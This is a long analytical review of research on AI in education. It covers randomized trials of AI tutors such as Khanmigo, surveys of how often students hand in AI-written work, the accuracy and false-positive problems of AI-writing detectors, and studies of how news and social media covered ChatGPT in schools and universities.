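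The design is careful and the gain is probably real, though the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google and Fab AI say the gain would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and that it equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The second figure sounds far more impressive only because pupils in poor countries typically progress so slowly in a year. Weidlich's question applies here too. Classes were assigned the package at random, so the package caused the gain, but it included pair work and class discussions as well as a chatbot. Google and Fab AI accept this, and write that their trial was "not a technological fix". Google's blog post, *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, describes the "positive profound effect" that AI can have.

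Pupils in Tennessee had Khanmigo one click away during daily remedial maths lessons for two school years, and almost all of them tried it. But Oreopoulos and Low, who have the messages for the second year, found that the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

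Pupils who use Khan Academy's exercises without AI gain about as much per hour of practice, so the exercises could explain the whole improvement. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

Khan had said much the same in April, four months before the trial came out. He told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for a lot of students and compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over. A geometry teacher in Indiana gave a less flattering reason, saying her students found Khanmigo frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and still would not give them the answer. The commentator Dan Meyer declared the idea dead in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*.

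Khan rejected that reading. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he wrote that he had been talking about the first version, and that the new one prompts pupils to explain their thinking without waiting for them to ask. The Tennessee data include a small, early test of this approach. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically during exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote in it. The full redesign goes further and came after their trial ended, so it may do better.

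When the trial appeared, Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, asked readers to focus on a figure of 0.14 rather than 0.06 and 0.08, but he misdescribed how the researchers had calculated it. He wrote that they had isolated the pupils who stayed in remedial lessons for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low actually scaled up the result for all pupils to estimate the effect of a full year of participation. Pupils left the remedial lessons when their scores rose, so counting only those who stayed would have excluded many whom the programme had helped, and the researchers explain at length why they avoided doing so. The 0.14 estimate is legitimate for a school that can keep pupils in the programme, but, like the smaller figures, it measures the effect of the whole programme and does not isolate the chatbot's contribution.

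The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Liu and colleagues randomly gave half of the 30 instructors a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that answered questions from the course materials. Students in their sections got lower grades, and their participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Yet only about 15 percent of the students with access used the chatbot. Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations. If that drop came entirely from the students who used the chatbot, each of them would have lost 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, on average. That loss would be nearly as large as Bloom's two-sigma gain, even though many of these students opened the chatbot only once.

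In the commentary *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) makes this objection and adds that "tutoring" is the wrong word. The chatbot gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutor mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. Another explanation seems more likely than harm from the chatbot. Instructors with access may have taught or graded a little differently, and with only 30 of them, a few strict graders on one side could make a large difference. The estimate of 0.29 is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

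Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who requested and co-wrote the study, said "We don’t have clear findings from the study". She has held back the chatbot from the rest of the campus. Few institutions had tested such a tool on their own students before buying or building it for everyone, so Maryland deserves credit for doing so, even if the results were unclear.

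None of the three trials measured writing. Two tested maths, and Maryland's included English courses but measured only final grades, which combine essays with exams, attendance and other factors. However, the writing coach Khan describes depends on students seeking criticism, and in two of the three trials most students did not seek any help. Pupils also made little use of another AI tutoring programme. LA School Report writes that they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two half-hour sessions.

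Students who do use an AI tutor can learn from it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students a chatbot to prepare for an exam with prize money at stake. Those students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than students with only the textbook. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, among students who had accepted an invitation to take part. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools lecturers had made for their own courses. One tool, similar to a writing coach, helped students connect the evidence in a case study to the ideas of the course without revealing the solution.

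These results fit with those from Sierra Leone. The tutor works better when a teacher, a prize or an experimenter gets students to use it. The results also fit with Bastani and colleagues' trial, in which pupils with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on their own and pupils with a restricted one did not. For writing, a coach that comments on a draft would be the restricted kind, and ChatGPT told to "improve this" would be the unrestricted kind.

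### Who gains

Supporters of AI tutors have always argued from fairness, because good feedback costs money. Their example is a hypothetical student who has nobody to read her draft. Khan makes the argument most sharply against bans. He writes that a school that bans AI puts up "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape", because rich families will find tutors for their children whatever schools do.

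The trials give this argument little support so far. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, so a pupil who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens gaps in this way. In Maryland, the estimated loss among students whose parents had not been to college was more than twice that of other students, though this figure comes from the same doubtful estimate. Students there with weaker school grades were more likely to use the chatbot, so it did reach some of the people it was meant for.

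A ban would still be unfair if pupils who need a tutor could not get one elsewhere. But most students have a free chatbot on their phones, and almost every pupil in Tennessee opened Khanmigo at least once. Richer pupils' advantage is an adult who notices that they are stuck and makes them try again. Khan has moved towards this view, telling Chalkbeat that the "biggest lever" was investing in people.

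Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, while the Tennessee programme cost about $15. A gain of 0.06 may be worth that price to a district that will never be able to afford intensive human tutoring, although the exercises might have produced most of the gain without the programme's tutor.

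## Cheating: how much there is and whether it can be detected

In Britain, 94 percent of undergraduates say they have used AI for assessed work, and 12 percent say they have put its text directly into an assignment. Universities prove AI cheating against roughly 0.5 percent a year. Any of these figures could support a headline about students and ChatGPT, but most people want to know how many students cheat with AI undetected, which none of them measures.

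The student who had ChatGPT improve her history essay used AI, but whether she handed in its text as her own depends on how much it rewrote and what her college allows. Her lecturer never noticed, so she does not appear in any misconduct record. If she did break the rules, researchers can only estimate how many undetected cases like hers there are.

### Students who use AI

The 94 percent figure comes from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and weighted their answers to match the student population. The figure was 89 percent a year earlier and just over half the year before that.

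Most of this use is not ghostwriting. Sixty-one percent of the students had asked AI to explain a concept, 49 percent had used it to summarise an article, and 39 percent had used it to structure their thoughts. Savanta asked what students had "ever done", so someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain inflation counts the same as someone who uses it for every essay.

American teenagers report less use. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) in autumn 2025. Fifty-four percent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, including 10 percent who did all or most of their schoolwork that way. About a third had used one to edit something they wrote. As The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) pointed out, Pew did not ask whether chatbots had written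 the teenagers' essays, so the 10 percent may include some who do every assignment themselves and use a chatbot only for help.

Pew did ask about other people's cheating, and 59 percent of the teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Among those who used chatbots for schoolwork themselves, it was 76 percent. These answers are impressions, so a few widely known cases in a large school could lead most students to say that cheating happens somewhat often. The teenagers also had to decide what counts as cheating, and Michael Robb of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Education Week that both teachers and students find that line hard to draw.

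### Students who hand in its text

HEPI found that 12 percent of students had included AI-generated text directly in assessed work, up from 8 percent in its previous survey and 3 percent in the one before. In a YouGov poll of 1,027 British undergraduates in summer 2025, a similar share, one in seven, had submitted work that AI had produced partly or entirely, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

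Neither figure measures cheating exactly. In the HEPI survey, 15 percent of students considered it acceptable to include AI text directly, and some courses now encourage or require students to use AI. But 25 percent had put AI text into their work after editing it, which many lecturers would also call cheating.

Students may also lie about breaking rules, even in an anonymous survey. The largest study of the question tried to avoid this problem by using an indirect method to estimate how many people did something without asking each of them to admit it. More than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public research universities took part in spring 2024, and Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, published the results with colleagues in Science in May 2026.

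In an interview with Chirikov for Berkeley's news service, Kapoor writes that at least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Since about two-thirds of the students used AI, that would be about 6 percent of all the students. The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university* (2026) gives the 9 percent without limiting it to AI users, which makes cheating sound about 50 percent more common.

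Twenty-six percent of daily users had cheated with AI, compared with 7 percent of monthly users. Chirikov says he does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more. He also calls the estimate conservative, because it counts only students who recognised that what they did was not allowed.

Two biologists criticised the study in *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The researchers had asked students whether they submitted AI-generated content as their own work, which leaves out using a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions. This may explain why biology students, who take many such tests, appeared unusually honest. The narrow question is an advantage, however, for anyone interested in writing. The critics also complained that the data were two years old. That objection is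 harder to answer, and Chirikov himself said the survey felt as if it came "from a past life already".

These surveys suggest that between one in twenty and one in seven students have handed in AI-generated text as their own. The more recent figures are towards the top of that range. The range is rough because the surveys come from different countries and used different questions. They are still better evidence than the Intelligent.com poll of January 2023, which counted any "help" with a written assignment.

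### How "everyone cheats" and "cheating has not risen" can both cite data

In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University say that for years before ChatGPT, 60 to 70 percent of American high-school students admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. After ChatGPT appeared, the figure stayed about the same or fell slightly. Journalists could accurately cite this research to report either that most students cheat or that AI has not increased cheating.

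*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Lee, Pope and two colleagues, compares anonymous surveys from the same three high schools before and after November 2022. Few other researchers had such data. The surveys covered more than 1,900 students, according to 112.ua's *What the panic about kids using AI to cheat gets wrong*, a summary of an article by Lee. Cheating as a whole stayed relatively stable, although some kinds changed more than others. Most of the students thought they should not be allowed to have a chatbot write an entire paper.

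The total could have stayed stable even if pupils changed how they cheat. The surveys cover many kinds of cheating, such as copying homework, getting test questions in advance and inventing an excuse to miss a test. A pupil who copied one piece of homework in October 2022 and had ChatGPT write all her essays a year later would count as one cheat both times, although by then she had stopped writing her own essays.

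Later surveys also found little change. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports that patterns of cheating had not changed among 4,354 students at six high schools, surveyed roughly a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), from Challenge Success, a non-profit affiliated with Stanford's education school, covers three rounds of surveys up to autumn 2025, each with between 6,499 and 22,460 responses. Most kinds of cheating held steady, but fewer students worked together when told to work alone, slightly fewer copied homework, and slightly more used AI without permission.

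Challenge Success suggests that students may be turning to chatbots for help they used to get from classmates. The figures fit that explanation, though different schools may have taken part in each round. The first round was also in early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so these data cannot show whether AI cheating jumped in 2023. HEPI's figures for British undergraduates point to a much steeper rise, but they count only the use of AI text in assessed work, which hardly existed before ChatGPT, so a rise from near zero was inevitable.

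### Proven and undetected cases

British universities' records show the same kind of substitution. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) drew on freedom of information requests to 155 universities, 131 of which provided some data. These universities proved almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in the 2023–24 academic year, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Early figures suggested about 7.5 for 2024–25.

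Over the same period, proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2, and The Guardian expected it to fall again to about 8.5. Plagiarism and AI cheating together came to about 20 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 and a projected 16 in 2024–25. So the headline about AI cheating was correct, but apparently fewer students overall were being caught submitting work that was not their own.

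Students had not necessarily become more honest, because a lecturer has no source to compare with a generated essay. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, told The Guardian that AI use is "near impossible to prove". Universities also keep records differently, and more than a quarter of those that replied did not yet record AI misuse as a separate offence in 2023–24.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted work written entirely by AI to five undergraduate psychology modules, covering every year of the degree. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions. On average, they graded the AI work half a grade boundary higher than real students' work.

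This is stronger evidence than the Minnesota law exams, whose graders knew that ChatGPT had written some of the papers. Scarfe and colleagues found that markers in one subject at one university missed 94 percent of the work that AI had written in full. This is sometimes misread as showing that 94 percent of cheats escape, but a student who cheats on ten assignments has ten chances of being caught. The researchers also could not measure how many real students cheat.

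If universities caught only 6 percent of the students who handed in AI-written work, then 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students would mean that about 85 per 1,000 had cheated (5.1 ÷ 0.06), or 8.5 percent, which is within the range of the surveys. This is a rough calculation, and the agreement may be luck, since universities do not prove every case they suspect and students can cheat more than once. Still, it seems unlikely that the number of proven cases is close to the total.

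In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students, and the sector body Advance HE published research drawing on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It concluded that students could frequently use AI "in ways that cannot be reliably detected".

### Detectors, from remedy to scandal

Software meant to detect machine writing appeared almost as soon as the headlines about ChatGPT. Edward Tian, a student at Princeton University, put his detector, GPTZero, online on 3 January 2023, the day Chalkbeat reported New York's block on ChatGPT. People used GPTZero 30,000 times in its first week, and it crashed.

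The first version of GPTZero relied mainly on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text generators tend to choose likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. For example, "The French Revolution began in 1789" is easier to predict than a sentence comparing the Bastille to a bad tooth. GPTZero also measured how much the sentences varied, on the theory that people write less evenly than machines. The weakness of this approach is that many people also write plain, predictable sentences, as schools teach them to do.

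Later detectors work in other ways. *Style as a Confound* (2026) sorts 13 publicly available detectors into three groups. Some use simple statistics about each word, some compare probabilities from language models, and others are classifiers, which learn the difference between human and machine writing from large collections of both. GPTZero switched to a classifier in autumn 2023.

OpenAI released its own classifier in early 2023 and withdrew it the same year because it was not accurate enough. OpenAI said the tool labelled human writing as AI-written 9 percent of the time, according to The Young Reporter, a student publication in Hong Kong. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector within six months of ChatGPT's release and claimed a false-positive rate below 1 percent. According to Undark (2025), the California State University system paid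 163,000 dollars for the detector in 2025, on top of what it already spent on Turnitin.

The most notorious accusations of that spring relied on ChatGPT itself rather than a detector. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when it replied that it had. ChatGPT cannot recognise its own writing, and GPT-3 had already misclassified Sharples's prose as computer-written. The university later said that no student had failed the course or missed graduation because of the accusations.

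Real detectors made mistakes too. Globeistan's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* reports that Taylor Hahn, a university lecturer, questioned a student whose paper Turnitin had flagged. The student immediately showed Hahn drafts and highlighted copies of the readings. Turnitin then flagged most of another paper, which Hahn had seen develop from outline to draft. Over the spring semester, Hahn noticed that Turnitin flagged international students' work much more often.

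Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested that suspicion in 2023 by running seven widely used detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. The TOEFL essays that every detector got wrong had especially low perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words, which makes their prose easier to predict.

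The detectors' average error on 91 TOEFL essays was 61 percent, a figure critics still quote. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) cited it in November as evidence that detection had failed, without mentioning that it described software from early 2023. Goldbach's company sells a rival product that tracks the writing process.

Students who write in a generic or formulaic way, including some neurodivergent students, are also at risk of being wrongly flagged, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work*. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms attributed to AI, lists three students who said that detectors had wrongly flagged them. One was neurodivergent and another spoke English as a second language. The third ended up on academic probation, although she said she had used Grammarly only for minor edits. In June 2026 Superhuman,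 the company behind Grammarly, bought the AI detector GPTZero.

In HEPI's latest survey, 42 percent of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 percent the year before. One student described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays", despite not using AI for the work.

### What newer tests found

The best commercial detectors have improved greatly since Liang's study. Bloomberg tested leading detectors in 2024 and found that they wrongly flagged 1 to 2 percent of essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and a newer detector, Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT, which were very unlikely to have been written with AI. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive.

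The rates depended heavily on how the researchers interpreted the results. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed". When the researchers counted that label as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. It also rose when they judged applicants by all their essays together, because each essay was another chance for a mistake.

In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives when GPTZero and Pangram classified 200 human texts. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 200 right. The texts were also of types such as research abstracts, Wikipedia pages and news articles, which differ from student writing.

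The two detectors also disagree on some texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. GPTZero classed 108 of those 500 as human. If they disagree on student essays too, whether a student is accused of cheating could depend on which detector her university bought.

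Text that a person wrote and AI tidied is a harder problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detectors on published research abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. These flags were correct in the sense that AI had changed the text, but a correct flag could still lead to a false accusation if a university allows students to correct their grammar with AI. Better software will not solve this problem, because the text does not show what the lecturer permitted.

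### Why a small error rate produces many false accusations

Even a good detector can mislead a lecturer who treats its result as proof. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 100. The detector catches 90 of these, but it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 900, which is 18 essays. So 18 of the 108 flagged essays are honest work, and one accusation in six is false.

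The detector in this example is right about 972 of the 1,000 essays, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97 percent accuracy. But more than 3 percent of its accusations are wrong, because there are nine honest essays for every machine-written one, and wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest essays adds up. The proportion of machine-written essays, which statisticians call the base rate, matters as much as the detector's quality.

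The table repeats the calculation with other error rates and a lower base rate. The detector catches 90 percent of the machine-written essays in every row.

| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Cheats caught | Honest students flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 100 | 9%, the rate for OpenAI's withdrawn classifier | 90 | 81 | 47% |
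| 100 | 61%, the average on Liang's TOEFL essays | 90 | 549 | 86% |
| 20 | 2% | 18 | about 20 | 52% |

The detector is as good in the last row as in the second, but fewer students cheat, so more than half of the accusations are false. A lecturer whose students rarely cheat should therefore trust the software less than one whose students often cheat, but neither lecturer knows which kind of class they have.

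If every honest essay had the same independent 2 percent chance of being falsely flagged, a student who wrote 40 of them during a degree would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). In practice, errors are more common for students whose style resembles a machine's, so some would be flagged repeatedly and most never.

This argument does not rule out every detector. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, as in the first row, only one accusation in a hundred would be false, which is probably better than a lecturer's instinct. The newer tests suggest that the best detectors may come close to this rate on wholly human text if a university ignores "mixed" results. But it would then miss many students who mixed their own writing with a machine's.

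### American universities drop detectors

By October 2026 many universities in the United States had decided against using AI detectors. AFP notes in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) that chatbots have made large-scale cheating easier than ever. The University of California's campuses in Los Angeles and San Diego stopped using Turnitin's detector in 2024. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business now tells staff that detection tools are "highly unreliable" and not approved for use.

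Universities elsewhere did the same. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that Waterloo in Canada discontinued Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. Curtin in Australia followed in January 2026. British universities had not, although HEPI called the evidence for doing so "overwhelming".

False positives are the main reason universities give, but the difficulty of proving a case also matters. Chirikov told Kapoor that a lecturer who correctly suspects a student of using AI can still spend a long time trying to prove it, and that detectors are in a "never-ending battle" with software designed to defeat them. Sharples had predicted as much before ChatGPT came out.

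Many other institutions now treat the scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and some are setting thresholds above which they may discipline a student, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. A fixed threshold is hard to defend, because the same score is weaker evidence of cheating in a class where few students cheat. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to ask for drafts and notes, as Hahn did.

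The detectors of 2023 could fairly be called "highly unreliable", but that is too harsh for the best ones of 2026, at least on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Universities still have good reason not to punish a student on a detector's score alone. Without detectors, though, they depend on markers' judgement, and the markers at Reading missed 94 percent of the AI-written work.

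## What counts of news coverage found, 2022 to 2025

Since early 2023, several research teams have measured how newspapers covered ChatGPT in education, with very different results. One team found concerns about academic integrity in almost nine out of ten articles. Another placed only one article in fourteen under a topic that included integrity, and rated about two-thirds of the coverage positive. The teams used different material and counted different things, which probably explains most of the difference.

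### A hundred early articles

Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan (2023), in *ChatGPT in higher education*, made one of the earliest counts. They collected 100 articles about ChatGPT and universities from news outlets in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, up to February 2023. They counted each article under every theme it raised.

| Theme | Articles out of 100 |
|---|---|
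| Concerns about academic integrity | 87 or 88 (the paper gives both) |
| Ways to keep students from using ChatGPT | 87 |
| Productive uses in teaching | 58 |
| Whether universities can detect AI writing | 51 |
| ChatGPT's errors and limitations | 50 |
| A university's policy | 41 |
| Effects on learning | 32 |
| A particular student caught using ChatGPT | 20 |
| Benefits for disadvantaged students | 10 |

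Cheating was clearly the most common topic, but the articles were less one-sided than the headlines about the death of the essay, and more than half discussed productive uses. Twenty-two articles described a university that had not yet decided on a policy, 18 described one that had banned ChatGPT, and 10 described one that allowed it. Writers who wanted to allow ChatGPT mostly argued that it was too hard to ban (25 articles) or that students would need it at work (24), though they seldom explained what for. Thirteen articles compared it to the calculator and nine to Wikipedia.

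More articles discussed whether universities could detect AI writing than discussed what students might fail to learn by using it. Emig's old argument that people learn by writing appeared in less than a third of the sample.

The figure of 87 depends partly on how the researchers chose the articles. They looked for articles that discussed ChatGPT in relation to academic integrity, teaching responses or university policy, so any story about cheating at a university qualified. They left out articles about its use in research. The share that mentioned cheating was probably lower among all news articles about ChatGPT and universities.

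Sullivan and colleagues also used software to mark positive and negative language. It marked 912 positive and 1,034 negative instances (47 and 53 percent), with some of each in every article. That is surprisingly even for articles mostly about cheating. But words like "threat" and "plagiarism" are negative whatever the writer thinks of ChatGPT, so this kind of count is a poor guide to the writer's position.

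### Whose voices the articles included

Of the 100 articles, 79 cited university staff and 30 cited students. In four of those 30, the only student was Edward Tian, who built the detector GPTZero, and two more cited students only through survey percentages. The remaining 24 barely outnumber the 22 that quoted ChatGPT's output or its maker, OpenAI.

The other students in the coverage were often cited as examples of cheating or spoke anonymously. Sullivan and colleagues suggest two innocent reasons for this, which are plausible but don't explain why so few reporters called students. Staff had to respond first because they set the assignments and rules, and ChatGPT came out just before the holidays, when fewer students were on campus.

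The researchers may have undercounted students as authors. They report only two articles by students, yet they quote several student newspapers, including The Tufts Daily and The Brown Daily Herald. Even so, an article by a student journalist can still mainly present the views of professors.

Surveys are a weak substitute for students' own accounts, partly because people get the numbers wrong. Sullivan and colleagues, for example, write that "over one-third" of the students in Intelligent.com's January 2023 poll were using ChatGPT for written assessments, but the poll's figure was 29.4 percent.

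The articles rarely mentioned students who have nobody to read their drafts, although supporters of AI tutors often do. Of the ten articles on disadvantaged students, four said that ChatGPT might make it less daunting to start an assignment or ask for help, and three said that it could help people who were not native speakers of English. One mentioned disability, but not in connection with assessment. Sullivan and colleagues regret the lack of coverage because they consider the opportunities for such students "exciting". But in February 2023 nobody had tested whether ChatGPT helped these students, so reporters had little to report except what other people hoped it would do.

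### The finding that coverage was mostly positive

Sun and colleagues reached a much more favourable result with 198 American articles from November 2022 to October 2024. They rated 129 of them (65 percent) positive and 69 negative. Their method cannot support treating that percentage as the share of the press that approved of ChatGPT in colleges.

The rating software's reported accuracy of 88.89 percent came from a test on only nine articles, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 percent to nearly 100 percent.

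The software also had to label every article positive or negative. Suppose that 60 of the 198 articles favoured ChatGPT, 69 criticised it and 69 were neutral. If the software labelled all the neutral articles positive, it would count 129 positive articles, the same number Sun and colleagues found, even though more articles criticised ChatGPT than favoured it. There is no evidence that this happened, but the 65 percent figure doesn't rule it out.

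The scores do not measure how positive or negative an article is, either. Sun and colleagues sorted the articles into six topics and listed the highest and lowest score in each. The highest scores all fall between 0.8476 and 0.8486, and the lowest all fall between −0.8334 and −0.8322. The software in effect sorted the articles into two groups, and the differences within each group are too small to mean anything.

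One of the two lowest-scoring articles reports Stanford-led research that found chatbots could repeat racist misconceptions about medicine. It is not about students. Another article near the bottom describes how a student used fake emails to defraud Lehigh University of a full scholarship. A third is about the students at Texas A&M University–Commerce whom the university cleared of cheating. A negative rating makes sense for all three because the stories are unhappy, but the Texas article criticizes an instructor's mistake, so it would be odd to count it as evidence that the press disapproved of students using ChatGPT.

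At the other end, "Discovering the Potential of ChatGPT and AI Tools at UNC Charlotte", from the university's own publication, Inside UNC Charlotte, received one of the two highest scores. It describes the university's workshops and sample syllabuses for staff. University-affiliated outlets supplied 56 of the 198 articles, or 28 percent, and a university's news office has little reason to criticise the university's own programme. *Disappointment or hype*, a study of general AI coverage in three leading American dailies, found a similar pattern. Their tone was mostly cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

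In the most extreme case, if all 56 university articles were positive, only 73 of the other 142 (51 percent) would be positive, barely a majority. The true figure is probably between 51 and 65 percent, if the software's ratings are right.

Sun and colleagues explain their result differently. They think people see AI in higher education as a chance for reform more than they do in business or security, so reporters write about solutions. Their scores by topic give this some support. Articles on policy, curriculum and teaching were the most common (77 of the 198) and had the highest average score, 0.58. The 14 articles on admissions and academic integrity had the lowest, −0.29. This order is plausible even from weak software, because articles about new courses usually sound more positive than articles about cheating.

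*Sociotechnical Imaginaries of ChatGPT in Higher Education*, a second paper by the same three researchers, Sun, Unlu and Johri, also covers 198 articles from the same two years. The two papers agree because they use the same material, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The second paper also shows that coverage of jobs, skills and human-centred learning was uncertain at first and gradually became cautiously optimistic, while coverage of ChatGPT in college admissions remained mostly negative.

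### Risk as the largest theme

Basch, Hillyer and colleagues (2026), in *Media Framing of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, covered a longer period than the other American studies. They screened 2,369 items from January 2023 to September 2025 and kept 542 articles that focused on education. They coded each mention of a theme, rather than whether an article raised it, and counted 3,469 mentions, or about six per article. Risk was the largest theme, with 21.6 percent of mentions, followed by public perception and debate with 15.0 percent and the education technology industry with 13.4 percent.

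Basch and colleagues conclude that early coverage treated AI in education mainly as a matter of policy and risk, and secondarily as a matter of teaching. Yet almost four-fifths of the mentions were not about risk. The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. Their risk category combines misinformation, invented facts, privacy and academic integrity. If they had counted these separately, public debate might well have ranked first instead of risk.

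The counts show that cheating took up less of the coverage than Sullivan's 87 articles might suggest. It was one part of a category that made up about a fifth of the mentions. Most of Sullivan's articles mentioned cheating, but an article can do that and still be mostly about something else.

Dong, Ngai and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional attitudes toward the use of ChatGPT in U.S. higher education*, looked for emotions in 984 online news articles and found four main ones, which they call concern, confidence, scary and grappling. People were concerned about integrity, bias and privacy, and confident that ChatGPT could improve teaching and academic success.

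### British headlines, and news in other countries

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, produced the most alarming numbers. They sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 into themes, and put 248 of them, or 37 percent, under "impending danger". Another 77 described mistakes or misuse that had already happened. Only 89, or 13 percent, described something good that AI could do. (The text of the paper says 11 percent, but 13 is what the count gives.)

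Discussions of ChatGPT in education often cite this study, but it covers AI in general. Headlines in the danger group typically concern lost jobs or Elon Musk's fear of "annihilation". One of the few examples about schoolwork, from The Northern Echo, reads "Expert says children use AI for homework… but don't worry". Roe and Perkins could not decide which group it belonged in and left it unclassified.

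Headlines also exaggerate, as the one on Marche's essay did. Studying them is still useful because many people read nothing else, but the results don't show what the articles argue.

According to Sun and colleagues' review of earlier research, Freeman and Aoki found that Japanese media concentrated on bans in schools, while Malaysian media stressed ChatGPT's potential to transform education. Tang and Chaw found that the adoption of ChatGPT was the most discussed subject in the Malaysian newspapers they studied. Meißner found that German online news outlets mentioned opportunities more often than risks up to April 2023, and that education was among the fields they wrote about most.

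These differences may reflect local events rather than national attitudes. If one country's schools ban ChatGPT and another's hold workshops on it, reporters will cover different events, and counts of their coverage will differ.

### TikTok, Twitter and Reddit

Early social media posts were more positive about ChatGPT than newspapers were. Tlili and others who analysed tweets found more praise than criticism, and TikTok videos seem to have been more favourable still. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023) describes a study by Haensch and colleagues, who found that TikTok videos mostly promoted ChatGPT for writing essays, coding and answering questions. The researchers worried that the videos neglected drawbacks such as false or biased answers.

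Part of the explanation must be who posts. Someone who has found a way to finish an essay in a minute has more reason to make a video about it than a student who tried ChatGPT and was unimpressed. A newspaper reporter covering the same story would call the university, which would talk about its rules.

The largest study of social media, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026), analysed 270,000 posts and comments about AI from 26 education forums on Reddit. They date from November 2022 to April 2026, a longer period than any of the news studies covered, and come from students, schoolteachers and university staff. The study used a topic model to identify 17 themes, including academic integrity, teaching, policy and anxiety about careers.

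Yüce and colleagues found that in the early period the forums were caught up in an arms race between detecting AI and evading detection. The press also described an arms race. Sidorkin quotes a headline from The Chronicle of Higher Education, "Nobody Wins in an Academic-Integrity Arms Race". But newspapers seldom included students' own accounts of it.

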